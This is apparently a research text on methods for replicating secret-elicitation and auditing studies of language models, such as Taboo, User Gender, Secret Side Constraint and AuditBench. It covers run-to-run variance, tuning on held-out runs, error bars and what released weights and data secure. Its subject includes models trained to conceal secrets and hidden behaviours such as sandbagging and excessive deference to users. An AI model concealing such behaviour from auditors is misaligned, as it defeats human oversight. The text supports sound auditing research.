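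Running the internalization check only on models that resisted elicitation also biases the result, because a User Gender model that never learned the gender can still produce the right answer by luck. If one of the two failed runs had done so, a replicator would exclude only the other, count the lucky guess as a success and report six successes in nine, or 67%.

Concealment needs more care than internalization because how well a model conceals its secret directly affects how hard the secret is to elicit. Excluding every model that reveals its secret in more than 1% of replies to direct questions leaves only the models that conceal best, while a 20% limit also includes models whose secrets are easier to elicit. The success rate would then depend on the limit, even with the same elicitation method. It seems better to exclude only models that plainly fail to conceal, and to publish each remaining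 run's concealment score next to its elicitation score. Readers can then see whether low elicitation scores come from the models that conceal better.

Sheshadri and colleagues set a reasonable precedent for handling defects when they replaced AuditBench's KTO models. They did so because of a fault in the training data, not because of how easily the models' secrets could be elicited.

### Settings chosen on the models they are tested on

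Even with sound models, the replicator has to fix the settings of the elicitation method. Using the logit lens requires choosing a layer, the token positions and how many tokens the auditor sees. Cywiński and colleagues set all three separately for each family. For Secret Side Constraint, they read the activations at the encoded instruction and passed the auditor only 10 tokens, compared with 200 for User Gender. For fuzzing, they tried combinations of layer and noise level and kept the best.

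For user persona sampling, they tested all 100 combinations of ten assistant messages and ten openings for the user's turn on each of the two Gemma families. They made these choices using validation prompts, separate from the prompts they later used for scoring.

Elicitation choices can matter a great deal. In validation on User Gender, where guessing gives 50%, the ten candidate openings for a prefilled answer scored between 44.6% and 88.0% and averaged about 59%. Six scored below 59%. The percentages are consistent with 92 trials per opening, which is too few to distinguish those six from guessing. Prefilling with the best opening scored 95.45% in the main test, but someone who picked an opening at random would more likely have concluded that prefilling barely works. On Secret Side Constraint, by contrast, all ten openings scored 98% or more, so the choice hardly mattered.

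Separate validation prompts guard against a setting that suits only particular questions. They do not guard against a setting that suits only particular weights, because the validation and test prompts go to the same models. In a simplified form, the average score of a setting on a given run is

score = average for the recipe + (setting × run) + prompt noise

where the middle term is how much better or worse the setting does on this set of weights than it does across runs of the recipe in general. Choosing the highest validation score favours settings for which this term happens to be large. New prompts remove the lucky part of the prompt noise but leave the middle term untouched. Only a new run removes it.

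The bias grows with the number of settings tried. Suppose all candidates are equally good on average, the middle term varies between them with a standard deviation of 8 points, and there are enough prompts to ignore the noise. The best of ten independent normal draws lies about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner would look about 12 points better than it is. With 100 candidates, the bias would be about 2.51 standard deviations, or 20 points. The 8 points are hypothetical, since nobody has measured this term for secret-keeping models. Similar settings would also not be independent, which would make the bias smaller.

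The two versions of the elicitation paper give a little evidence on whether settings carry over to retrained models. In the first version, the best Taboo opening reached 17% in validation when Cywiński and colleagues added noise to the activations, compared with 2% on the retrained models.

The User Gender openings have the same lowest and highest scores in both versions, to the decimal, although the researchers retrained those models too. An exact match would be unlikely if they had repeated the validation, so they probably chose the opening on the old models and then scored it on the new ones. If so, the opening transferred very well. In both cases, the data mix changed as well as the weights, so neither shows the effect of a new seed alone.

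Cywiński and colleagues had already read layer 32 with a sparse autoencoder in the May paper, on an earlier set of Taboo models. If they kept that layer for October, the October scores depend less on tuning to the October weights than the phrase "selected empirically" suggests.

### Tuning on some runs and testing on others

The remedy is to split the trained models, as well as the prompts, into tuning and test sets. The replicator tunes the method on some runs, records every setting, and then scores the method once on the remaining runs. The fixed settings should include the auditor, its instructions and any judge, since the auditor's prompt can affect the score as much as the choice of layer does. With ten runs per word, three might be used for tuning and seven for testing.

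The split between tuning and test runs should match the claim. If all the runs share one dataset, a setting that exploits a quirk of that dataset will work on the test runs but fail on regenerated data. Similarly, if the tuning and test runs share the same secret word, the settings may suit only that word. To support a claim about Taboo models in general, the test runs should use words that the tuning runs did not.

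If there are only a few runs, the replicator can rotate which one is held out for testing. With five runs, the replicator tunes the method on four and scores it on the fifth, repeating until each run has been the test once. If the best layer or prompt differs greatly between rotations, the method has no stable best setting.

AuditBench comes closest to this design, with its 12 SFT-trained models for tool development. Sheshadri and colleagues used these models to compare nine steering strengths, 11 thresholds for filtering sparse autoencoder output and 15 for the logit lens. They judged each setting by whether the tool's output pointed toward the hidden behaviour, not by whether the agent named it. This probably limits how closely the settings could fit the final score.

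Counting those 12, which the main results include, the benchmark's 56 models fall into three groups:

| Models | Number | Relation to the tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Six development behaviours, SFT | 12 | Used for tuning |
| Same six behaviours, KTO | 12 | New concealment training, but familiar behaviours |
| Other eight behaviours, all four recipes | 32 | Not used |

A clean test would use only the 32 models in the last group. The paper reports results for every model, so anyone can recompute the averages for that group without new experiments. One of the paper's showcase results comes from outside the group, on the document-trained model that opposes AI regulation, which was among the 12 used to choose the filter. Sparse autoencoders raised the agent's success on that model from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16.

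The split also separates behaviours rather than training runs, so it can test whether settings carry over to new behaviours, but not whether they would still work after retraining a model on the same behaviour.

### An auditor who tunes on the model at hand

One objection is that frozen settings are unrealistic. An auditor examining a suspicious model has only that model and would try several layers and prompts on it, so scoring the method with settings from other runs could understate how well it works in practice.

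This is a fair point, but it applies only to tuning that the auditor could carry out. An auditor who doesn't know the secret can't compute the validation scores above, because they count correct answers. The auditor can still tune using signs that don't require the answer, such as how often the model refuses, how coherent the output is, or whether repeated guesses agree. Cywiński and colleagues made a similar distinction when they left out a many-shot prompt tailored to Secret Side Constraint. The prompt worked better in early trials, but to use it an auditor would already need to know how to build and decode such instructions.

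Some steps can adapt to each model without tuning in this sense. Sheshadri and colleagues computed a new steering vector for each model from the same prompt pairs, then applied it at a strength fixed beforehand. An auditor could do the same with an unknown model, so this step belongs in the frozen procedure.

The replicator can therefore report two scores for each test run, one with frozen settings and one after re-tuning on that run, and state whether the re-tuning used the known secret. If it did, the second score is an upper limit on what an auditor would achieve. Comparing the two scores helps explain a failed replication. If the frozen settings fail on a model that passed its checks but the re-tuned settings succeed, the secret is still accessible and the original settings were too specific. If both fail, the method cannot elicit the new model's secret, at least with the settings tried.

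## Estimating and reporting run-to-run variance

An error bar shows how much a result would probably change if researchers repeated some part of the experiment, so its size depends on which part they repeat. Asking the same model the same questions again usually gives a similar score, but retraining it first may not. The error bars published for secret elicitation appear to cover only the variation from repeating the questions.

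### What published error bars cover

Cywiński and colleagues print a ± after each score in their detailed benchmark results, such as 1.10 ± 0.63 for the baseline on direct Taboo prompts. Neither the tables nor the description of the metrics defines the symbol, but the reported values rule out some meanings.

The ±0.63 is too large to be the standard error of the mean over all trials, which would be 0.19 points for 3,000 independent trials with a 1.1% success rate. The ± can't always be the spread between trained models either, because Secret Side Constraint has only one model and its scores also have a ±.

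The best clue to what ± means is in the validation of the Taboo prefixes, where two of the scores are 1.0 ± 2.2 and 2.0 ± 2.7. Suppose each of five repeats used the same 20 prompts. One correct guess in total would give scores of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5%, with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 2.2. One correct guess in each of two repeats would give a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 2.7. These match the reported scores, so the ± there is very probably the standard deviation between repeats of the same prompts on the same weights.

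The main results mostly fit this reading. For Taboo, ten repeats of 300 trials each (100 prompts on each of three models) would have a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points at a 1.1% success rate. On Secret Side Constraint, prefilling scored 95.89 ± 0.02. GPT-4 rates those guesses in whole numbers from 0 to 10, so scores that average 95.89 out of 100 have a standard deviation of at least 4.9 points. The standard error over 1,600 prompt-response pairs would then be at least 0.12, so 0.02 is too small to include differences between prompts.

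The baseline on Taboo hint prompts, 42.1 ± 5.7, fits less well, because ten repeats of 300 trials should have a standard deviation of at most about 2.8. If the researchers computed the spread separately for each word and averaged the three, the limit would be about 4.9, which is closer to the reported 5.7. The released evaluation code should settle the question.

If this reading is right, the error bars are easy to misinterpret. On the direct Taboo prompts, user persona sampling scored 7.17 ± 0.55 and prefilling scored 4.33 ± 0.52. The wide gap between these ranges shows only that user persona sampling would probably score higher again on the same questions with the same three models.

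Even individual models' scores would not isolate the effect of the seed, because the models also have different secrets: the word in Taboo and the user's gender in User Gender.

AuditBench, by Sheshadri and colleagues, has a similar limitation because its 16 agent runs per model and tool all test the same weights. Suppose the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs without a tool and 8 of 16 with it. Fisher's exact test would give a two-sided p-value of 0.0155, which is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the tool made no difference.

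That would be reasonable evidence that the tool helps on this trained model, but not evidence about the recipe. Picking the most striking case would also overstate the tool's benefit, since 56 models and 12 tools give 672 such comparisons, and up to about ten of them could reach this level by chance.

Pooling several models does not help if the test still treats each agent run as independent. With Petri, the agent identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 of 64 without it. Treating all 128 runs as independent gives p < 0.0001. But the runs come from only four models, each with its own recipe. An exact test on the four per-model differences has 16 possible combinations of plus and minus signs, so its two-sided p-value can't fall below 2/16, or 0.125, even if the tool helps on all four models.

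### A formula for runs and trials

A simple model separates the two kinds of variation. Suppose a researcher trains J models with the same recipe and different seeds, then runs n independent trials on each. Every model has a true success rate, meaning the rate it would show over unlimited trials. Let p be the average true rate over all the models that the recipe could produce, and τ the standard deviation of the true rate between them. The variance of the average measured rate is then

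variance = τ²/J + p(1 − p)/(Jn)

The first term comes from retraining and shrinks only if J grows. The second comes from the limited number of trials and shrinks with the total, Jn. (Strictly, the numerator of the second term is p(1 − p) − τ², but the difference is negligible here.)

Suppose p is 0.6, τ is 0.10 and the researcher can run 1,000 trials in all. The value of τ is hypothetical, since nobody has measured it for a secret-keeping model.

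| Models | Trials on each | Standard error if τ is ignored | Actual standard error | Typical 95% t interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.5 points | 10.1 points | Cannot be calculated |
| 3 | 333 | 1.5 | 6.0 | ±25.7 |
| 5 | 200 | 1.5 | 4.7 | ±13.1 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.5 | 3.5 | ±8.0 |
| 20 | 50 | 1.5 | 2.7 | ±5.7 |

With one model, the usual calculation gives a standard error of 1.5 points, but the real uncertainty about the recipe is 10.1 points. Running a million trials on that model would reduce that uncertainty only to 10.0 points.

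The t interval is the mean of the models' measured rates plus or minus t·s/√J, where s is the standard deviation of the J rates and t is a multiplier that allows for estimating s from few runs. The multiplier is 4.30 for three runs, 2.78 for five and 2.26 for ten, compared with 1.96 for a very large number. Going from three runs to five therefore halves the interval, although the standard error falls by only about a fifth.

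The formula also gives the best number of trials per model for a fixed budget. If training and checking one model costs as much as k trials, the variance is lowest at

n = √(k · p(1 − p)/τ²)

With k = 1,000 and the values above, n is about 155. In that case, a researcher would do better to train more models than to run 1,000 trials on each.

### Shared prompts and repeated replies

The formula treats every trial as independent, but elicitation trials usually aren't. In the October Taboo test, the 1,000 trials on each model are ten replies to each of 100 prompts, and all models get the same prompts. A fuller version needs separate terms for runs, prompts and replies:

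variance = σ²(run)/J + σ²(run × prompt)/(JM) + σ²(reply)/(JMR) + σ²(prompt)/M

M is the number of prompts and R is the number of replies to each. The run term is the τ² introduced earlier. The run × prompt term measures how much the prompts that reveal the secret differ between retrained models, and the reply term measures how much replies to the same prompt vary. The last term measures how much harder some prompts are than others for every model. It is included only if the claim extends to new prompts, and training more models does not reduce it.

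Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, used this equation for small game-playing agents, with maps in place of prompts. He trained 30 agents with memory and 30 without, tested each on the same 64 maps, and re-tested the finished agents three times. Getting an interval of ±5 points on the difference between the two kinds of agent would take 21 seeds for a claim about only those maps, and 178 for a claim that also covered new maps. For the broader claim, adding maps would take much less work than adding seeds.

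Repeated replies matter in opposite ways for the two kinds of claim. If a claim extends to new prompts, ten replies to the same prompt that always agree count as only one trial. More generally, if the outcomes of replies to the same prompt have correlation ρ, R replies to each of M prompts are equivalent to about MR/(1 + (R − 1)ρ) independent trials. For 100 prompts with ten replies each and a correlation of 0.5, that is 182 trials. At p = 0.6, the standard error for one model is then 3.6 percentage points, compared with 1.5 if the replies were independent and 4.9 if they always agreed.

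If the claim covers only those 100 prompts, agreement between replies leaves little noise to average out, and the binomial term p(1 − p)/n overstates it. Prefilling is the clearest case, because rerunning a prompt at temperature 0 gives the same completion. The auditor's guess can still vary, because the auditor also receives ten different ordinary replies to each prompt.

### How much of the variation is real

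Retrained models' scores vary because of both retraining and sampling. For the 25 retrained image generators in *The FID Lottery*, the standard deviation was 0.438 between the models' average scores and 0.137 between samples from the same model. Retraining therefore accounts for about 91% of the variance in a single score. Ten times as many samples from one model would have cut the sampling standard deviation by two thirds without changing the standard deviation between models.

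With 25 models, the average score was 34.74 ± 0.18 (95% t interval). Five models with the same spread would have given an interval of about ±0.54.

In Reveron-Fonseca's study, evaluation noise accounted for 16% of the variance between seeds for the agents with memory and 37% for those without. It accounted for 76% when he reduced each learning curve to a yes-or-no verdict on whether the agent had learned the task. Re-testing the same saved weights changed that verdict for 8 of the 30 agents with memory. To detect a difference of 10 percentage points, he would need 11 seeds using the success rate and 93 using the verdict.

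These agents are tiny networks trained by reinforcement learning, so the percentages don't transfer to Taboo. The warning about verdicts probably still applies, because the May Taboo paper's main measure is also a verdict, based on whether at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If a method succeeds on 7% of independent attempts, it has a 52% chance of at least one success in ten. A new set of ten attempts on the same weights would reverse the verdict about half the time. Reporting the number of successful attempts for each model avoids this problem.

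The best remedy depends on which kind of variation is larger. With 16 agent runs and a success rate of 35%, an AuditBench model's score has a standard error of 12 points, more than the hypothetical τ of 10, so more agent runs would make the scores noticeably more reliable. For a Taboo model with 1,000 trials, extra trials on the same prompts would hardly improve reliability.

### Estimating the spread from five runs

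The following invented results are for five Taboo models trained on the word "gold" with different seeds. Each of two elicitation methods has 200 trials per model, one reply to each of 200 prompts.

| Seed | Method A | Method B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 44% | 8 |
| 2 | 71% | 57% | 14 |
| 3 | 58% | 55% | 3 |
| 4 | 66% | 54% | 12 |
| 5 | 48% | 45% | 3 |
| Mean | 59% | 51% | 8 |
| Standard deviation | 9.5 | 6.0 | 5.0 |

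Method A's mean is 59%, with a t interval of ±11.8 points. The standard deviation of 9.5 points includes trial noise, so it slightly overstates τ. The noise variance for each run is about p(1 − p)/(n − 1), which averages 11.8 in squared percentage points. Subtracting this from the observed variance of 91 leaves 79.2, so the estimate of τ is √79.2, or 8.9 points. If the subtraction gives a negative number, the usual practice is to report τ as zero and state that this was done. An estimate of zero does not mean that seeds have no effect.

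Five runs give a very rough estimate of the spread. If the true rates follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the standard deviation of 9.5 points is 5.7 to 27.4 points. With ten runs, the interval would be about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. A paper based on three or five trained models should therefore present τ as a rough figure, and should allow for a much larger value when using it to predict how many seeds the next study needs.

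*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* uses a simpler measure that suits small counts. It divides the observed spread between success counts by the spread expected from independent coin flips with a common success rate. A ratio near 1 shows no sign of extra variation. For method A above, the ratio is 7.5.

The robot study also calculated the ratio for repeated tests of the same model. For one model type, Diffusion Policy, the ratio was 3.0 between models and 2.2 between repeated tests, so much of the apparent effect of training could have come from testing the arm on different days.

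### Comparing two methods on the same models

Researchers should compare two methods by applying both to every trained model and analysing the per-model differences. In the example, the average difference across the five models is 8 points, with a standard deviation of 5.0 and a standard error of about 2.3. The 95% interval runs from 1.7 to 14.3 points, so method A appears to be better.

Treating the two columns as results from unrelated models gives the same 8 points but an interval of about −4 to 20. The paired analysis is more precise because the models that are easy for method A also tend to be easy for method B, and subtraction removes what they share. If τ_A and τ_B are the spreads for the two methods and r is the correlation between their true rates, the between-run part of the variance is

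(τ_A² + τ_B² − 2r·τ_A·τ_B)/J

Two prefilling prompts would probably have a high r, since a model that resists one is likely to resist the other. Prefilling and the logit lens exploit different things, so their r could be low or even negative. With a low r, pairing would narrow the interval only slightly. With a negative r, it would widen the interval, but the wider interval would be the correct one for those models.

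A t interval assumes that the differences are roughly normal, and five values are too few to confirm this. An exact sign test makes weaker assumptions, but it needs at least six runs to reach p < 0.05 (two-sided), even if the same method wins every time. With five runs, the lowest possible p-value is 0.0625.

Comparing two recipes is harder, because each recipe has its own trained models. Researchers often pair the models by seed, hoping that runs with the same seed will be similar. Two recent studies suggest that pairing helps little. In Reveron-Fonseca's work, the scores had standard deviations of 8.7 and 8.2 points for the two kinds of agent. If a shared seed made no difference, the paired differences should have a standard deviation of about 12.0 points, and the published interval implies 12.2.

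The other study is about benchmark contamination, in which a model has seen test questions during training. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) trained small language models with and without public test questions in their data, using ten seeds per condition. They measured how much better each model did on the public wording than on rewritten versions. Their interval for the Qwen 2.5 model implies that the paired differences have a standard deviation of 8.5 points. Differences between unrelated runs would have a standard deviation of 8.6 points if every condition varied as much as the clean one. Pairing by seed does no harm, but a replicator comparing two recipes should plan for as many runs as they would need without it.

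### What a few successes can show

Sometimes each run is scored only as a success or failure, using a threshold fixed in advance. If the method succeeds on all J runs, the one-sided 95% lower bound on its success rate across runs is 0.05^(1/J). For five successes in five runs, the bound is about 55%, so the results are consistent with a method that fails on up to about 45% of retrained models.

| Runs, all successful | One-sided 95% lower bound |
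|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 59 | 95% |

This calculation suits a safety argument that depends on a method working nearly every time. The individual success rates are more informative for ranking methods, because the bound is the same for a method that barely passes the threshold on five models and one that scores 99% on each.

A clear failure can be informative even with very few runs. If a paper implies that a method nearly always works on models trained by a given recipe, one failure on a properly checked model counts against that claim. The same failure would not be surprising if the paper claimed only that the method works on average.

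### Resampling runs and prompts together

The t interval in the example covers variation between runs but treats the 200 prompts as fixed. To include both, a researcher can use the multi-bootstrap that Sellam and colleagues published with their 25 BERT models:

1. Draw J runs at random from the J available, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw M prompts in the same way, and keep all the replies to each prompt together.
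3. Average the scores of the drawn runs on the drawn prompts.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the averages as the interval.

To compare two methods, the researcher applies both to the same resampled runs and prompts and records the difference for each resample. Resampling individual prompt-reply pairs instead would treat a thousand replies from one model as a thousand independent observations, which is the same error as in the single-model case above.

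The bootstrap is unreliable with few runs because it only resamples the observed runs, which tends to make its intervals too narrow. With five runs, a bootstrap interval over runs is typically about 63% as wide as the t interval, so ±13.1 points would become about ±8.3. With 20 runs, it is about 91% as wide. With fewer than about ten runs, it is safer to report the t interval over runs, together with a separate bootstrap over prompts.

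Two earlier papers describe the methods in more detail. Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) covers standard errors for grouped questions and paired comparisons between language models. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier et al., 2021) covers variation from training. It separates algorithmic, data and implementation sources of variance, as *The FID Lottery* notes.

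Separating the sources of variance matters because a study that varies only one will underestimate the total. In *The FID Lottery*, the standard deviation between models was 67% of the full value when only the initial weights changed and 51% when only the data order changed. An error bar over "seeds" is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper lists what the seed controlled.

### Deciding the number of runs in advance

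No single number of runs suits every study. Opoku and Banahene fixed their analysis before training, using the trained model as the unit of analysis and ten seeds for each condition in two model families. In SmolLM2, planting the public questions raised the advantage on the public wording by 2.0 points, with an interval of 0.6 to 3.4. In Qwen 2.5, the advantage rose by 4.3 points, but the interval was wider, from −1.8 to 10.4.

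The larger effect was less certain because scores for Qwen 2.5 varied about four times as much between runs. At that spread, detecting a true effect of 4.3 points with 80% probability would take about 31 seeds. Opoku and Banahene conclude that they detected the planted questions in only one of the two families.

A short pilot helps in choosing the number of runs. For a paired comparison, the approximate requirement at 80% power is

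J = 7.85 · s²/δ²

where s is the standard deviation of the differences between runs and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. With s = 5.0, as in the invented example, a difference of 5 points needs about eight runs. A difference of 3 points needs about 22. Since a pilot of five can easily underestimate s by half, it is prudent to plan for more, and for small J the t multiplier adds one or two further runs.

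Adding seeds until a result becomes significant is invalid because each extra test raises the chance of a false positive. Testing at the 5% level after five runs and again after ten raises that chance to about 8%. A researcher can avoid this by registering the final number of runs in advance, or by adding runs until the confidence interval reaches a set width, regardless of which way the result points.

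Reveron-Fonseca's study shows how to handle comparisons added partway through. He wrote down the seeds and comparisons before the runs started. When he added a comparison after looking at interim results, he labelled it exploratory and reported it without a verdict.

### Many secrets trained once, or few secrets trained often

A replicator with enough compute for 20 models could train 20 words once each, one word 20 times, or something in between. If the success rate differs between secrets with a standard deviation of σ_s, and the replicator trains S secrets K times each, the variance of the average is

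σ_s²/S + τ²/(SK)

plus trial noise. The product SK is fixed at 20, so only the first term depends on the design. With hypothetical values of σ_s = 15 points and τ = 10, and ignoring trial noise, the options compare as follows.

| Design | Standard error for secrets of this kind | Standard error for these secrets only | Can it estimate τ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 secrets, 1 run each | 4.0 points | 2.2 points | No |
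| 10 secrets, 2 runs each | 5.2 | 2.2 | Yes, from 10 pairs |
| 4 secrets, 5 runs each | 7.8 | 2.2 | Yes |
| 1 secret, 20 runs | 15.2 | 2.2 | Yes, for that secret |

For a claim about secrets in general, training one model per secret gives the most precise average. This is the argument for the design of AuditBench and the May Taboo models, whose averages can be sound even though failures on individual models remain unexplained. Training 20 models on a single secret, such as "gold", gives a very good estimate for that secret but almost no information about others, such as "river".

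Two runs per secret seem the best default. In this example, they raise the standard error from 4.0 to 5.2 points, but they also provide an estimate of τ, which single runs cannot do at any sample size. Half the average squared difference between the two runs of each secret, minus the variance from trial noise, estimates τ². If the budget doesn't allow two runs for every secret, repeating even five of the 20 gives a rough estimate.

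Using more seeds per secret makes sense when the secrets are fixed. The October Taboo benchmark uses the same three words for everyone, so a claim about models trained on those words needs more runs rather than more words. More seeds also make sense when a study is about training, such as whether adding chat data makes a word harder to recover.

### A reporting template

A report should list every run, because a mean and standard deviation can hide the pattern. Five models with success rates of 100, 100, 100, 0 and 0% have the same mean as five models at 60%, but need a different explanation. *The FID Lottery* similarly found that when only the data order changed, most models scored nearly the same and a few did much worse.

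A report should also account for runs that produced no score. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* lists how many models it trained and tested under each recipe, with the reason for every gap. It tested only 10 of 20 models under one recipe because the arm did not move, and it lost others when the computing platform ended their training jobs. It also warns that the intervals for some comparisons treat attempts as independent and so understate uncertainty when results differ between models.

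The template below uses the invented "gold" results. It assumes that the replicator trained seven models and excluded two under a rule set beforehand.

| What to report | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Method A beats method B on models trained on "gold" with this recipe and dataset |
| Runs planned, trained and excluded | 7 planned, 7 trained, 2 excluded (seeds 6 and 7) for failing the internalization check; rule fixed before elicitation |
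| What varied between runs | Initial adapter weights, data order and hardware noise |
| What stayed fixed | Secret word, training file, base model, hyperparameters, software, auditor and elicitation settings |
| Where the settings came from | Tuned on three other runs, which do not count here |
| Trials | 200 prompts, one reply each, the same prompts for every run |
| Success rate for each run, seeds 1–5 | A: 52, 71, 58, 66, 48%; B: 44, 57, 55, 54, 45% |
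| Checks for each run | Internalization and concealment scores for all seven models |
| Average and interval | A: 59% ± 11.8 points (95% t interval over five runs) |
| Paired difference | 8 points, 95% t interval 1.7 to 14.3 |
| Estimated spread between runs | τ ≈ 8.9 points for A, after subtracting trial noise; very uncertain with five runs |
| What the intervals cover | New seeds and new replies to these prompts |
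| What the intervals leave out | New prompts, secret words, training data, recipes and base models |
| Changes to the plan | None; otherwise the date, the reason and which results the researchers had already seen |

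## What releasing weights, data and code secures

A complete report lets readers judge a result, but they need the original researchers' files to repeat any part of it. Each kind of file lets them repeat the work in a different way.

| Released item | What others can do with it | What they still cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter weights | Re-evaluate the same models and test new methods on them | Learn how much a retrained model would differ |
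| Training data, script and settings | Run a seed replication, or change one part of the recipe | Recover the original weights exactly, unless the seed, software and hardware also match |
| Data-generation pipeline | Regenerate the data, or produce data for a new secret | Get comparable data if the model that wrote it is no longer available |
| Evaluation prompts and code | Give new models the same test | Check scores that came from randomly sampled replies |
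| Raw transcripts, readouts and ratings | Check the scoring, or change it | See how the model would answer anything else |

Raw transcripts are still useful once the weights are public, because sampling again at temperature 1 gives different replies. With the saved replies, someone could work out what the ± in the Taboo results means, or whether the auditor overlooked a secret word that was in its list.

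Saved outputs can let researchers apply a new scoring rule without retraining a model. In a study of AI tutors, *The learner who does not learn*, Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026) trained an open model, Qwen3-32B, to score higher on a measure of how well a lesson plan suits its student. The model learned to repeat the same choices in all five activities of a plan. When they rescored the saved plans under a rule that lets the student progress during the lesson, the trained model's advantage shrank from 0.37 to 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1.

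### A thorough release with one run per condition

The tutoring study also shows that releasing weights does not make the training reproducible. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz published their adapters, configuration files, datasets and scoring code, and they report that the adapters reproduce every analysis exactly. They also state that they did not fix the training seed and trained each condition only once. Anyone who reruns the training will get a different adapter, and there is no published measure of variation between runs to show whether the difference is unusual.

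This hardly matters for the main finding. The four adapters trained on the highest-scoring choices, with ranks of 1, 4, 8 and 16, all produced fully repetitive plans in every test case. The training examples had the same repetition, and the adapters had nearly memorized them.

The smaller results are less secure. The model's final output layer received 75% of the total weight change at rank 1 and 92%, 89% and 93% at the higher ranks. With only one run at each rank, the rise from 75% could be due to rank or chance. The four runs took about 10 hours in total, so four more runs at each rank would have added about 41 hours.

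Only the saved answers can exactly reproduce the figures for 589 of the cases, because the researchers sampled one answer per case at temperature 0.7 with no fixed decoding seed. Querying the released adapters again would give different answers.

The researchers released the weights and outputs, but not the training examples, for four other adapters, which learned to correct one type of choice at a time. So others can re-evaluate these adapters but can't retrain them with a new seed.

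### What is public for Taboo and AuditBench

Cywiński and colleagues announce the release of all their models and code. At least some of the training data is also on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. EvilScript describes *gemma-3-27b-it-taboo-gold*, a larger Taboo model, as trained on the "gold" dataset from Cywiński's account. Another third-party model, *gemma 3 12b it taboo song*, uses the refusal dataset from the same account. Together these cover most of what a seed replication for "gold" needs. The rest is ordinary chat data, which the replicator may have to sample again from Alpaca.

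Sheshadri and colleagues list the models, training data, data-generation pipeline, agent code and evaluation framework as part of the AuditBench release. Anthropic's shorter announcement mentions only the models, agent and evaluation framework.

| | Taboo, revised October recipe | AuditBench |
|---|---|---|
| Adapters | Announced as public | Public, including versions without concealment training |
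| Training data | "Gold" conversations and refusals are public | Announced as public |
| Data-generation pipeline | Not named separately in the release statement | Announced as public |
| Training seed | Absent from the list of hyperparameters | Absent from the description of training |
| Library versions | TRL, PEFT and Unsloth named without versions | Absent from the description of training |
| Licence | Absent from the release statement | Absent from the release statement |
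| Raw transcripts | Not named in the release statement | Not named in the release statement |

The code repositories may fill some of these gaps, and a replicator should check them before writing to the researchers. TRL, the training library used for Taboo, sets the seed to 42 unless the script specifies another, so the seed is recoverable if the script kept the default. That seed determines the adapter's initial weights only if the script set it before creating the adapter.

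A missing training setting can matter more for reproducibility than a missing seed. The published Taboo hyperparameters don't include the learning-rate schedule, the layers that received an adapter or the parts of each conversation that counted toward the loss. If the loss included the user's messages, training taught the model to write users' wrong guesses, which could affect user persona sampling. The description of *gemma 3 12b it taboo song* specifies both the layers and a loss computed only on assistant turns.

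It is also unclear which Taboo models are online. Cywiński and colleagues say that they retrained the models with chat, but not whether the earlier ones remain available. A footnote in the revised paper still gives "cloud" as the third word, although the results use "flag".

A replicator can tell the May models from the October ones by the rank in the adapter's configuration file, but the rank doesn't distinguish the two October generations. Upload dates may distinguish them. If they don't, the replicator can compare the models' constant shift toward the secret, which should be larger in those trained without chat.

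AuditBench has the opposite problem, because the Hugging Face account auditing-agents lists 154 models and the benchmark includes only 56. Some have "qwen_32b" in their names, although the paper describes Qwen 3 14B, and at least one has a behaviour, research sandbagging, that is not among the benchmark's 14. A table matching each published score to one file would prevent mix-ups.

*nla verbalizations on auditbench llama 70b*, a later project that tests another method on these weights, counts 84 Llama models, which combine 14 behaviours, two ways of implanting them, and three options for concealment (no concealment training, SFT or KTO). The 28 extra models without concealment training are useful because another group can start from them and retrain only the concealment, with new seeds.

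Neither release appears to include several training runs with the same recipe and secret. Releasing such runs could be simple, judging by two models outside secret elicitation. The names of *gemma2-profanity_s669_lr1em05_r32_a64_e1* (2026) and *gemma2-profanity_s3_lr1em05_r32_a64_e1* (2026) differ only in the number after "s", probably the seed. The rest of each name seems to give the learning rate, rank, scaling constant and number of epochs.

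### Base models and the files that go with an adapter

An adapter is useless without its base model. The configuration file normally names that model but leaves the exact version blank. The replicator should record the version and the model's numerical precision.

Cywiński and colleagues trained the Secret Side Constraint adapter on a copy of Llama compressed to 4 bits per weight, so the trained model has weights W₄ + (α/r)BA. Loading the adapter on the full-precision model gives W + (α/r)BA, which differs by W − W₄ in every matrix. The effect may be small, but a re-evaluation should start with the compressed version. Hosting services can also create a precision mismatch. For example, Featherless serves both profanity models in an 8-bit format.

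Sheshadri and colleagues merge AuditBench's two adapters by "summing their weights". Someone who adds the A matrices together and the B matrices together gets (B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) instead of B₁A₁ + B₂A₂, which adds two unwanted terms, B₁A₂ and B₂A₁. Merging software offers both kinds of sum, so anyone releasing a merged model should specify which one they used.

File size is a quick check on what an adapter file contains. A rank-64 adapter on all seven weight matrices in each of Llama's 80 layers has about 828 million numbers, or 3.31 GB at four bytes each. The weight file in auditing-agents' *llama_70b_synth_docs_only_increasing_pep*, a model trained only on documents, is this size. A correct merge of two such adapters would normally have rank 128 and take up 6.6 GB.

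The results also depend on the prompt format. Changing the chat template could alter the Taboo readouts, which depend on the markers that open the assistant's turn. AuditBench's models need a system prompt that identifies them as PRISM-4. Without it, a document-trained model may not show its trained behaviour at all.

### Judges and data writers that companies can withdraw

The families differ in how much their scores depend on commercial models. Anyone can repeat the elicitation scoring for Taboo and User Gender, which needs only an open auditor and the known answer. Secret Side Constraint scores depend on GPT-4's ratings, and AuditBench uses Claude models as both agent and judges. The internalization checks also use GPT-4 for Taboo and GPT-4.1 for Secret Side Constraint.

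If a company retires a judge model, a replicator needs the original guesses and their ratings to calibrate a new one. Suppose the old judge accepted 40% of the original guesses and the new judge accepts 46% of the same guesses (invented figures). If a retrained model then scores 45% with the new judge, it has done slightly worse than the original model, even though its score is higher than the published 40%.

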